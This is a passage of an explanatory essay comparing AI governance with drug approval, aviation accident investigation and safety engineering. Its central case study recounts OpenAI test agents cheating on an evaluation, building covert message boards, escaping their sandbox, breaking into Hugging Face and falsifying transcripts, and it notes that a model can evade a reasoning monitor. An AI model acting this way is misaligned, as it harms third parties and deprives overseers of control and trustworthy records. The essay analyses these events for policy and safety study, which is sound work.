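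Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out approval for AI. They point out that the FDA acquired its powers over most of a century, as statistics and pharmacology developed. Governments could begin with lighter rules, such as requirements to register models and report tests and accidents, and learn from them how to define the product and which tests predict harm. Those rules might or might not lead to approval later.

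This seems sensible for most of the harms that AI can do. But the FDA's powers grew through disasters after which the country could still pass better laws, and this gradual learning depends on the fourth condition, that a failure can be survived and corrected. Carpenter and Ezell concede that the worst AI risks may not allow this and that this could be a reason for strict rules from the start, but they don't resolve the conflict.

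### What the American government did in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company restricted who could use it. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the government was considering an order on future models. *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) quotes him as saying the models would be "released to the wild after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug".

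President Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but postponed the signing hours before the ceremony, saying the order "could have been a blocker". *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) cites reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks had each spoken to the president shortly before. The leaked draft, however, proposed a voluntary scheme that would have given the government access to the most capable models for 90 days before launch, and it expressly ruled out mandatory licensing.

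On 2 June, Trump signed a revised order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which companies can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models are covered, based on classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The order again states that it authorises no mandatory licensing. Congressman Don Beyer, a Democrat, criticised it as too weak, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026).

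Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 or the restricted Mythos 5. The company had just released Fable 5, a version of Mythos for general use with strict safeguards, and researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way round some of them. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties in his letter, which is described in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He did not say why the restriction was necessary, but cited laws on the export of civilian technology with intelligence uses.

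The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026), the company may have had as little as ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic argued that other models on the market could already do what the researchers had made Fable do, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. A White House official said the government had acted only after "begging them for hours to work with us".

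Access to Fable 5 resumed on 1 July after a nineteen-day break. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future models. DW reported that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls.

On 26 June, OpenAI also limited a release at the government's request, giving GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. In a statement quoted by RANE (2026), the company said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default". In early July, Sriram Krishnan, the White House's departing AI adviser, was still assuring people that there would be no formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). Three days after that article, Axios reported that the government had given GPT-5.6 "the green light" for a broad launch.

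Another proposal from this period was based on FINRA, a private body that American brokerage firms have to join. FINRA can fine or expel firms, and a federal agency supervises it. It oversees firms and their staff but doesn't approve each investment they sell. A similar body for AI wouldn't have to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. It would also be less like the FDA, because a company in good standing could release a model that nobody outside the company had tested.

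The government reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote on 13 October that it was still unpublished, so outsiders didn't know which models it covered. Six companies had signed the White House accord on 29 September, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

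Little had changed by the end of the year. *United States*, a late November overview by the lawyer Jonathan Tam, says that several bills before Congress would require audits or tests before release, but that none had become law. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the signatories of the accord met officials on 3 December, and each agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. These auditors can find problems, but nothing in the reported terms lets them block a release.

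Hassett's comparison was right that the government had a veto, but wrong about nearly everything that makes a veto useful. Measured against Carpenter and Ezell's definition, the government in 2026 had the power to refuse, at least in practice, but not the required tests that are supposed to justify a refusal. It also lacked most of the benefit that AI Now sees in the FDA. Görgen notes that the FDA is a civilian agency that must consult the public on its rules and publish its evaluations, and that companies can challenge its decisions in court. The government may learn a great deal about a model from an NSA benchmark, but customers, researchers and rival companies learn nothing from it.

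### Dean Ball's country without an FDA

Dean Ball, who worked on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan before leaving the White House, explained the Fable dispute with a parable on his blog Hyperdimensional. He asked readers to imagine an America with a large drug industry and no FDA, where officials boast that they don't license drugs.

One company warns that its new cancer drug cures at one dose and kills at a slightly higher one, so it will restrict who gets it. The government, unsure what to do, offers companies a voluntary safety review. The company has done its own study and skips the review. Then a few patients end up in hospital. The company says this is normal for a new drug and that the benefits far outweigh the harm. The government, which has no experience of regulating drugs and no longer trusts the company, bans the drug indefinitely. Within weeks, the country has gone from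 hardly any regulation to rules that almost every expert finds incomprehensibly strict.

Ball blames both sides. He writes that Anthropic was formally free to release Fable, but that a company already in open conflict with the government should have known better than to do so. The parable makes the government's case look stronger than it was, because the patients in it go to hospital, whereas the government disclosed no injury and no specific threat from Fable.

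Ball argues in a later essay, *What Should Be Done*, that the June order had created a licensing system in all but name. The essay carries a note that it doesn't represent OpenAI's views. He writes that one major problem is that nobody, including the officials who grant the licences, knows what a company must do to get one. He doubts that they could write a good standard soon. The government had hired someone with experience at OpenAI and Anthropic to run the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), its civilian testing body, and fired him within days.

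Delay is also more expensive for AI companies than for drug companies. Ball says that AI companies earn back much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period is six months, a 30-day wait takes up a sixth of it, but less than 1% of a drug's ten years of patent protection. He adds that companies can't learn how to make safeguards work without large numbers of real users, and that restricting the best models to a few approved organisations concentrates power. He expects the AI industry to conclude, as much of the cryptocurrency industry did a few years ago, that clear rules are far better than unpredictable enforcement.

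On 26 June he predicted that the government would refuse every general release until it had a standard. This was too pessimistic, since Fable was back within five days and GPT-5.6 had its permission within twelve, both before the framework existed. His complaint about unknown requirements still holds, because each company got its permission in private talks, and the next company can't tell from those talks what it would have to do.

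Unwritten rules have one advantage in that officials can change them quickly. Ball himself says that a standard published in June might be out of date by September. But the tests can change often while the procedure stays fixed and public. In outline, the Atlantic Council proposes that the government publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review, how serious a problem has to be, how much notice a company gets and how it can appeal. Before suspending a model, officials would have to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm and send it to Congress within 48 hours. The suspension would end after 30 days unless they produced new evidence. The 30-day limit wouldn't have brought Fable back any sooner, since the shutdown lasted only nineteen days, but the requirement for a written finding might have prevented the shutdown.

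### No licence, or a real one

Opponents of licensing see the same events as a warning. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* starts from the patients who have died waiting for the FDA to approve useful drugs. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) objects that nobody knows what made the models too dangerous to release, or what made them safe enough a few weeks later. It argues that the order may have created an FDA for AI in practice.

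The James Madison Institute is more worried about political power. If a company needs the government's approval to earn revenue, the government can demand concessions. The first may be reasonable ones about safety, but later ones may concern what a model can say. Carpenter and Ezell consider a company's dependence on future approvals a strength of drug regulation because it encourages good behaviour. But that dependence also makes a company obey a government that has other aims. The dependence is probably stronger in AI, where companies would need permission for a new product every few months.

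But the government had this leverage in 2026 without any licensing law, so declining to pass one doesn't remove it. Adam Conner, who later asked about the unpublished framework, shares the fear of abuse but reaches the opposite conclusion in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). He warns that under secret rules a president could name his own party's national committee a trusted partner with early access to a new model, and leave out the other party's. Conner wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, subject to disclosure and court review.

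The courts have so far said little about the Fable order. Just Security argues that judges would quickly stop a licensing system with no plausible basis in statute. The Commerce Department avoided that question by using an export law written for other purposes, and Anthropic complied and negotiated. A company losing sales every day has good reason to settle before a judge rules.

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, called in October for mandatory approval modelled on the FDA's. In 2023, Sam Altman asked the Senate for an agency that would license the most capable systems and could revoke their licences. The best argument for mandatory approval is that a company gains little by testing safeguards that mostly protect strangers, a problem that drug approval solved for clinical trials.

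"Licensing" varies widely between two proposals from the autumn of 2026. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework, which Crowell & Moring's *Proposed AI Governance Framework* (2026) summarises for health insurers, would keep covered models off the market until an independent audit confirms that they meet federal standards. This is close to the 1962 drug law, except that an auditor, rather than the FDA, would judge the evidence.

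Anthropic has said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Its draft bill, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), would make large developers test their models and admit outside evaluators. But only the Commerce Department could seek to stop a model, and it would have to convince a federal judge that there was a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The bill would have protected Anthropic from an order like the one in June. It is closer to the 1906 law, under which the government had to prove its case against a product.

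The choice between these proposals matters more for AI than it would for drugs. A good drug trial usually produces enough evidence to settle the question, whichever side has to prove its case. Evaluations of frontier models can't yet rule out a rare catastrophe, and they can seldom show that one is likely. A company that had to prove its model posed no such risk might therefore never get permission, while a government that had to prove the risk was real could hardly ever refuse.

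## Aviation accidents and whether AI can be made safe by experience

Even if tests before release can't settle whether a frontier model is safe, people can still learn from what goes wrong later. Airlines have learned this way for a century, and opponents of heavy AI regulation often cite their record. The method depends above all on the fourth condition, that a failure can be survived and corrected. In July 2026 a large group of AI agents (models that act on their own through software tools) broke into another company's computers. That failure met the condition, so the response to it is a fair test of how well the AI industry learns.

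### How a crash becomes a rule

In January 1954 a de Havilland Comet, the first model of jet airliner, broke up over the Mediterranean and killed all 35 people on board. The airline grounded its Comets. Nobody knew the cause, so engineers modified everything they thought might have been responsible, and flights resumed in March. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up and killed 21 people.

Government investigators put a whole Comet fuselage in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure inside it to imitate flights. It burst after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, from a crack at the corner of a window. De Havilland's test section had lasted about 16,000 cycles, but the company had earlier overloaded it in a strength test, which happened to make its metal more resistant to cracking than the metal in the aircraft in service. De Havilland redesigned the aircraft, and other manufacturers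 learned to test for metal fatigue more thoroughly.

Countries now follow common rules for accident investigations, written by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. The only purpose of an investigation is to prevent more accidents, and investigators don't assign blame. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates. It is separate from the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which matters because a bad FAA rule or a careless FAA inspector may have contributed to the crash. The board takes charge of the wreckage and the flight recorders, and it can compel people to hand over evidence. Airlines and manufacturers lend it experts who know the aircraft, but the board writes the conclusions. It publishes a probable cause and recommends changes, which it can't impose, but the government has to answer in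 writing within 90 days.

### Learning from crashes that nearly happened

In December 1974 a TWA crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but nobody had a way to warn TWA's.

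The FAA therefore wanted pilots everywhere to report near misses, but pilots were unlikely to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. According to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA, the FAA recognised this and asked NASA to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976. NASA does not disclose who filed each report. According to the system's newsletter, *CALLBACK*, it receives over 10,000 reports a month and has received more than 2.3 million in total.

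The FAA in effect gives up the chance to punish some honest mistakes in order to learn about them. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the FAA waives the penalty for a violation if the pilot sent NASA a written report within 10 days and has no other violation on record in the previous five years. The waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents.

Flying has become much safer. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of being killed was 1 in 350,000 boardings from 1968 to 1977 and 1 in 13.7 million from 2018 to 2022. The risk fell 39-fold, halving about every nine years.

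Fatal accidents are now so rare that single years are hard to interpret. The Flight Safety Foundation's summary of ICAO's official figures gives 0.11 fatal accidents per million departures in 2025, down from 0.27 in 2024. Yet deaths rose from 296 to 387, because one Air India crash killed 260 people. The rate for all accidents, most of which kill nobody, rose from 1.87 per million departures in 2023 to 2.56 in 2024, according to ICAO (2025). Uniting Aviation's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation's progress and its most urgent challenge* puts the 2025 rate at 2.2.

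In that article, ICAO's council president credits decades of work on identifying risks and learning from accidents. This is probably right but incomplete, because engines, radar and flight simulators also improved. AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* reports that the airlines' own association is worried about one weakness in the system, slow accident investigations, since no one can act on a cause until it is published.

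### What OpenAI's agents did in July 2026

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. In the evaluation, ExploitGym, a model gets a target program and must retrieve a hidden piece of data by using one particular flaw. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in parallel, each of which was supposed to work alone and without internet access.

Some tasks were impossible because the flaw didn't give access to the data. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, according to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents stuck on these tasks found that they could leave notes for one another in an internal store of software packages. They turned it into a message board, got onto the internet, and over several days broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR counted about 1,200 agents that used the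 board and about 700 that joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test was scored. Most of them already had the right answer, which they had worked out by cheating, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they had got it. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so they gained nothing. Some agents declined to take part, and a few wrote that the attack was plainly unethical. One agent held back at first because Hugging Face was outside its task, then carried on when another posted "GO".

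Like the airline in March 1954, OpenAI went back into service before it understood the failure, despite earlier warnings. An agent left the first such note during a training run on 12 May, and later that month an internal team saw an agent using a message board and getting onto the internet. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the software store. The security team closed the route it knew about and rebuilt the store, which wiped the messages, but the people in charge hadn't heard about the message board and didn't know what it meant. OpenAI approved a restart on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had a new board.

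Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it and that it didn't know whose agent it was. OpenAI's alarms went off on 19 July, and the company took responsibility on 21 July (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

OpenAI then paused part of its training and moved risky work onto more isolated computers. Its automated monitor of written reasoning hadn't been running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the monitor's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The company now requires monitoring whenever it trains or tests its stronger models with software tools. Staff who get a severe alert must pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also training its models to stop and report the problem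 when a task is broken.

### How the inquiry compares with an aviation one

OpenAI investigated itself and published its findings on 26 August. On the same day METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a separate report by two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. They had worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, spread over three visits. The terms were very different from those of an aviation inquiry:

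| | NTSB | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The law | An agreement with OpenAI |
| Scope | The board decides, and can examine the regulator | Seven questions agreed with OpenAI |
| Evidence | Wreckage, recorders and witnesses, by subpoena if necessary | Data and interviews that OpenAI provided on request |
| Publication | The board decides | OpenAI could remove non-public information |
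| Remedies | Recommendations that the government must answer | Outside the scope |

In practice OpenAI gave the investigators more access than these terms required. It had planned one two-day visit, but invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in their data, and the number of agent transcripts they could read grew from about 285 to about 1,300. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions beyond what the report points out.

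The investigators' dependence on OpenAI's invitation still affected their report. In a footnote, they write that they were aware they might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this influenced "judgment calls" in drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions. NTSB investigators don't face this pressure because they don't need an invitation from a manufacturer such as Boeing. Brad Carson, who runs an advocacy group for AI regulation, objects more broadly in *The people building the most powerful AI* (2026) that the inquiry took place at OpenAI's discretion and on its timeline. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) had described the same problem in *Frontier AI Auditing* in January, six months before the attack. They propose that independent auditors with deep access to company records review each company regularly and after any serious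 incident.

The evidence was also less reliable than a flight recorder. The agents believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts, so they researched how to falsify them. About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, all of them small experiments as far as METR could tell. Most transcripts were also far too long for the three investigators to read, so they had AI agents read them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack, where it accounted for about 5% of the agents involved. It tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it described a plainly deceptive step without making the deception clear. METR caught this and other errors, and expects that it missed some.

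The Comet investigators could find out why the metal cracked, but METR's agreement didn't cover how training had produced agents that behaved like this. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future inquiries to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the planned remedy would work, which it acknowledges could take weeks or months. OpenAI looked for causes itself and found that cheating and unauthorised messages had both become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack, and that training had reinforced some of the cheating. No outsider has confirmed this. OpenAI began releasing its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, eight days after the two reports came out. Aviation inquiries often take a year or more, and in that time an AI company may replace its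 model several times.

### Which incidents companies have to report

Some laws already require AI developers to report safety incidents. Since January 2026, California has required developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, and to warn the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Starting in January 2027, New York will require developers to report within 72 hours. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) lists Illinois as a third state with a frontier safety law.

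These duties mostly apply only after serious harm. The European definition covers deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights. California's also covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, and it is debatable whether the agents' experiments with their own transcripts meet California's test.

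No federal law required OpenAI to report the attack as an AI incident. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act, introduced two days after OpenAI's announcement, would give companies 15 days to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill leaves out incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. The attack began in a test, with a model that OpenAI hadn't released, so the bill might well not have covered the incident that prompted it.

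A Senate bill from Edward Markey comes closer to aviation practice. According to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*, the bill would create a five-member board with subpoena power but no regulatory role, require it to publish its findings, and set up voluntary, anonymised reporting of near misses. OpenAI asked Congress in September for mandatory safety rules that would include incident reporting, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. But members of a House subcommittee suggested in December that existing legislation might be enough, according to White's *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*.

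Aviation uses both mandatory and voluntary reporting. A duty to report works for crashes because they are hard to hide, but a near miss may be known only to the people who caused it, and they need a reason to report it. An engineer who sees an agent leave an odd note in a software store in May is in a similar position to the United crew in 1974. Other companies would have wanted to hear about the note because, according to METR, agents at other companies have improvised message boards too.

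### The argument for trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the general case for learning by experience in his 1988 book *Searching for Safety*. He objected to what he called "trial without error", the demand that nobody try anything new until they can show it will do no harm. He argued that people can't guard against hazards they haven't imagined, and usually discover such hazards by running into them. He concluded that a society that accepts many small dangers and corrects them will be safer than one that tries to prevent every danger in advance. It also benefits from new things that carry some danger but replace something worse.

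Wildavsky called the ability to recover from unexpected harm *resilience*, and contrasted it with *anticipation*, which means predicting and preventing harm. He accepted anticipation where people understand a danger well. He also discussed an objection from the philosopher Robert Goodin, who had argued in writing about nuclear power that trial and error is suitable only if the errors are small and people can quickly notice and correct them.

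In May 2024 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, compared calls for urgent work on controlling AI much smarter than people to demands in 1925 for a way to control aircraft that carry hundreds of passengers across oceans at nearly the speed of sound. He said nobody could have made such aircraft safe before the turbojet existed, and that they became safe through decades of careful engineering. The Comet supports him, since its makers found out about the cracks around the windows only after they had built the jet and flown it thousands of times. But learning this way requires that people survive a failure and can still respond to it. The two Comet crashes killed 56 people, and others were able to ground the fleet and build a water tank to test the fuselage.

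The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a more detailed reason to expect enough time to learn. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars learned in a similar loop, but took more than two decades, because developers could only safely make each round of driving a little more ambitious than the last. Narayanan and Kapoor think the same need for safety will slow most dangerous uses of AI.

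"AI as Normal Technology" recommends resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks. Governments would strengthen the things a model could be used to attack, for example by helping defenders use AI to find and repair software flaws, instead of trying to limit who has powerful models. This protects people against failures that nobody predicted, as Wildavsky wanted. It also avoids concentrating power in the few companies or agencies that would control the models. The paper warns that drastic restrictions would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

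The Hugging Face attack challenges Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that benefits and risks come mostly from using AI rather than developing it. The agents ran mainly on a model that OpenAI had never intended to release, so customers' caution did not slow its use. Another result is more favourable to their claim: OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. Products may therefore be considerably safer than experiments, as long as the experiments stay inside the company.

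### When one mistake is too many

In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark accepts that trial and error has worked so far. People invented the fire extinguisher and the fire brigade after accidents with fire, and seat belts and air bags after car crashes. But the more powerful a technology is, the more damage a single accident can do. With nuclear weapons and eventually with superhuman AI, he argues, one accident could outweigh all the benefits, so people have to get these technologies right the first time.

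In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares compare AI with space probes. Engineers can test a probe on the ground as much as they like, but conditions in space are different, and nobody can reach the probe to repair it after launch. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one team's software used pounds of force where another's expected newtons. Yudkowsky and Soares think that people would also be unable to repair an AI capable of defeating humanity, and that all earlier tests would have been on systems without that ability.

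Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI with nuclear reactors to illustrate speed and narrow margins. In a uranium reactor, each generation of neutrons causes the next, and about 0.65% of the neutrons come out late, typically by several seconds. If each generation is larger than the last by less than about 0.65%, growth depends on the late neutrons, and operators have time to respond. Above that margin, growth no longer depends on them, and the power can multiply many times over in less than a second. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI that improves itself to run away similarly, faster than its makers can react.

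The comparisons with space probes and nuclear reactors show how engineers can lose control of a single machine, but they don't prove the separate claim that nobody would get another try with AI. NASA learned from the loss of a Mars orbiter and has since put others around the planet, and engineers changed the remaining Chernobyl-type reactors after the 1986 explosion.

A small calculation shows how much depends on that claim. Suppose that each release of a new frontier model has a 1% chance of causing an irreversible failure. The chance of at least one such failure in 50 releases is

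1 − (1 − 0.01)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

or about 39%. Nobody has measured the 1%, and at one in a million the total would be only 0.005%. What matters more is whether the chance falls over time. If it falls by a tenth with each release, the total over 50 releases is about 9.5%. If it halves each time, the total is about 2%.

Crashes helped make aviation safer, but an irreversible AI failure couldn't reduce later risk in the same way. A run of releases without a disaster would also provide little evidence about the risk. If each release carried a 1% risk of disaster, there would still be a 60% chance of getting through 50 releases without one, and by the rule of three that record would only show that the risk per release was below about 6%. To reduce the risk, people therefore have to learn from tests, theory or smaller failures.

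### Whether small failures resemble the large one

People disagree about how much can be learned from an AI system's smaller failures. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody would give a system an important job before it had done well in minor ones, where a dangerous tendency to misread instructions would show up. Yudkowsky and Soares reply, in effect, that a capable system may behave well for as long as people can still stop it, so its record in minor jobs would look the same whether it was safe or was waiting until they couldn't.

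In 1983, engineers starting up a reactor in Lithuania similar to Chernobyl's found that the control rods, which are supposed to reduce the power, could briefly increase it as they went in. Three years later, the same effect contributed to the Chernobyl explosion. The designers knew about the problem but hadn't corrected it, and the operators at Chernobyl didn't know how serious it was. Even in a technology with very narrow margins, a small failure can give a useful warning, but people can still fail to act on it.

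The events at OpenAI follow a similar course. The message boards, the unauthorised internet access and the cheating all appeared on a smaller scale in May and June. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's own report describes signs that the company missed or failed to act on. When OpenAI searched its records afterwards, it found that some of the behaviour had become more common as training went on. This is good evidence for learning by experience, because better reporting inside one company might have prevented the attack.

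But unlike the metal in an aircraft, the agents did something like looking for a new weak point after a fix. OpenAI closed one route in early July, and they found another within a day or so. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers say that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI seems to agree, since it is also changing how it trains its models.

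People also learned as much as they did only because the agents wrote down what they were doing, often in plain English, and never managed to falsify more than small parts of the record. That may not last, since GPT-6.2 Astra can sometimes evade OpenAI's monitor when told to try. Even if a new failure resembles earlier ones, the resemblance is little help if the model has learned to keep the failure out of the transcript.

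So far, small failures have resembled somewhat larger ones, which is a strong reason to investigate them as thoroughly as aviation does. It is much less clear whether they also resemble an irreversible failure. The agents in July were trying to get a passing score, and neither report describes them trying to make themselves impossible to shut down. METR had earlier suggested that investigators of such incidents ask whether the agents would have done something much worse in other circumstances. The answer would be more relevant to this dispute than anything else in the inquiry, but the question was outside the scope that METR had agreed with OpenAI.

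## Hazard analysis, safety cases and the criticism from safety engineers

Safety engineers search a design for possible harms before anyone uses it, which they call *hazard analysis*. In some industries they must then write a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. This work matters even more if some AI failures would be irreversible, because accident investigators can start only after something has gone wrong. But several safety engineers complain that AI companies do very little of it, and that most of what people call AI safety is about something else.

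A simple example from *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows how the methods work. An office agent resolves conflicts in a user's calendar, using tools that list events, change an event and send an email. The user books a treatment appointment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a meeting with Bob. The agent offers to move the meeting to 3 p.m., and the user agrees. The agent then emails colleagues about the change and reveals the appointment.

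### Listing the ways each part can fail

*Failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA) goes back to military projects of the 1940s. Analysts go through a system part by part, or a process step by step, and write down how each one could fail, why, and what would happen. *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) describes how they then score each failure from 1 to 10 for how severe it is, how often its cause is likely to occur, and how hard it is to detect. A detection score of 10 means the existing checks would almost certainly miss the failure. Analysts multiply the three scores to get a *risk priority number* and address the failures with the highest numbers first.

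A short version for the calendar agent might look like this, with scores made up for illustration:

| Tool | Failure | Effect | Severity | Frequency | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List events | Leaves out an event | Double booking | 3 | 8 | 7 | 168 |
| Change event | Moves a meeting that had to stay put | User misses an important client | 6 | 4 | 6 | 144 |
| Send email | Uses a wrong address | Confidential plans reach a competitor | 10 | 2 | 6 | 120 |

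Double bookings rank highest by the product, and the leak ranks lowest. But suppose a leak costs $1 million and happens once in 10,000 tasks, while a double booking costs $100 and happens once in 20. Leaks then cost an average of $100 per task, and double bookings cost $5.

Multiplying the scores is misleading because they are only ranks. A failure with a frequency score of 8 is more frequent than one with a 2, but not necessarily four times as frequent. Here it is 500 times as frequent, and a failure of severity 10 is 10,000 times as costly as one of severity 3. The product also favors the wrong repairs, since improving detection by one point lowers it by 24 for double bookings but only 20 for leaks. One remedy is to deal with every failure of severity 9 or 10 first, whatever its product. In 2019, the American and German car industries replaced the multiplication in their joint handbook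 with a priority table that gives severity the most weight.

FMEA can also miss harm that arises when working parts interact, and better scoring can't fix that. In the story about the appointment, every tool worked. The agent got an accurate list of events, moved the right meeting and wrote to the right people. The harm came from passing correct information from one tool to another. An analyst might still think to add a row for emails that reveal too much, but going through the tools one at a time wouldn't prompt her to do so.

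### Looking for unsafe commands when nothing has failed

Nancy Leveson, the safety engineer who compared software with high-pressure steam engines, proposed in the early 2000s that engineers treat safety as a problem of control. She and John Thomas later turned the idea into a method called *system-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), which engineers have used in aviation, spaceflight and nuclear power. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) sets out its four steps.

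The analyst first identifies what people could lose. The calendar agent's user values privacy, and the other people at a meeting want to hear promptly if it's rescheduled. She uses these potential losses to identify hazards, such as an email containing details that its recipient isn't allowed to see.

She then draws a diagram of who controls what. The firm decides which tools the agent has, the user gives the agent instructions, and the agent controls the calendar and the outgoing mail. Commands go down the diagram, and information about what has happened goes back up.

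Next she takes each command and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe. For "send an email", these might be:

- The agent doesn't send one, so Bob turns up at noon.
- The agent sends one that reveals why the meeting has moved.
- The agent sends it too early, before the user has agreed to the new time.
- The agent stops too soon, after telling three of the five people invited.

Finally, she works out how each unsafe command could come about. For the email that reveals the reason, one cause is that the agent can read the appointment's title but has no information about who else may read it. Another is that the user saw a question about moving a meeting but never saw the email, so the user's approval didn't cover the email. FMEA would probably have missed this, because a confirmation button that works as designed isn't a failed part.

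Doshi and colleagues derive two design rules from the analysis: an email must leave out anything private to people other than its recipient, and each attendee must get one email after every change to an event. A separate program would check each command before it runs, so that the agent can't ignore the rules. The user would confirm only doubtful cases, since people stop reading confirmation requests when they get them constantly.

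Doshi and her co-authors tested the rules on a mathematical model of the agent, using software that tries every sequence of steps up to a certain length. The software quickly found leaks without the rules but none with them, and the agent could still reschedule meetings when the rules applied. This is a stronger result than a low failure rate in tests, but it depends on every event being correctly labelled as private or not. They hadn't yet built the checking program for a working agent.

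STPA doesn't require probabilities, so analysts can use it when they have none. But it gives them a long list of things that could go wrong and no way to tell which matter most.

### What analysts have found in AI systems

Shalaleh Rismani and her colleagues have done much of the work of trying these methods on machine learning. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) is based on interviews with 30 people at six companies whose jobs involved the social and ethical risks of AI. Most described their work as improvised and liked the structure that FMEA and STPA would bring to it. But a product manager said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at". A research scientist pointed out that a large model's functions are hard to list one by one because they have no clear boundaries inside it.

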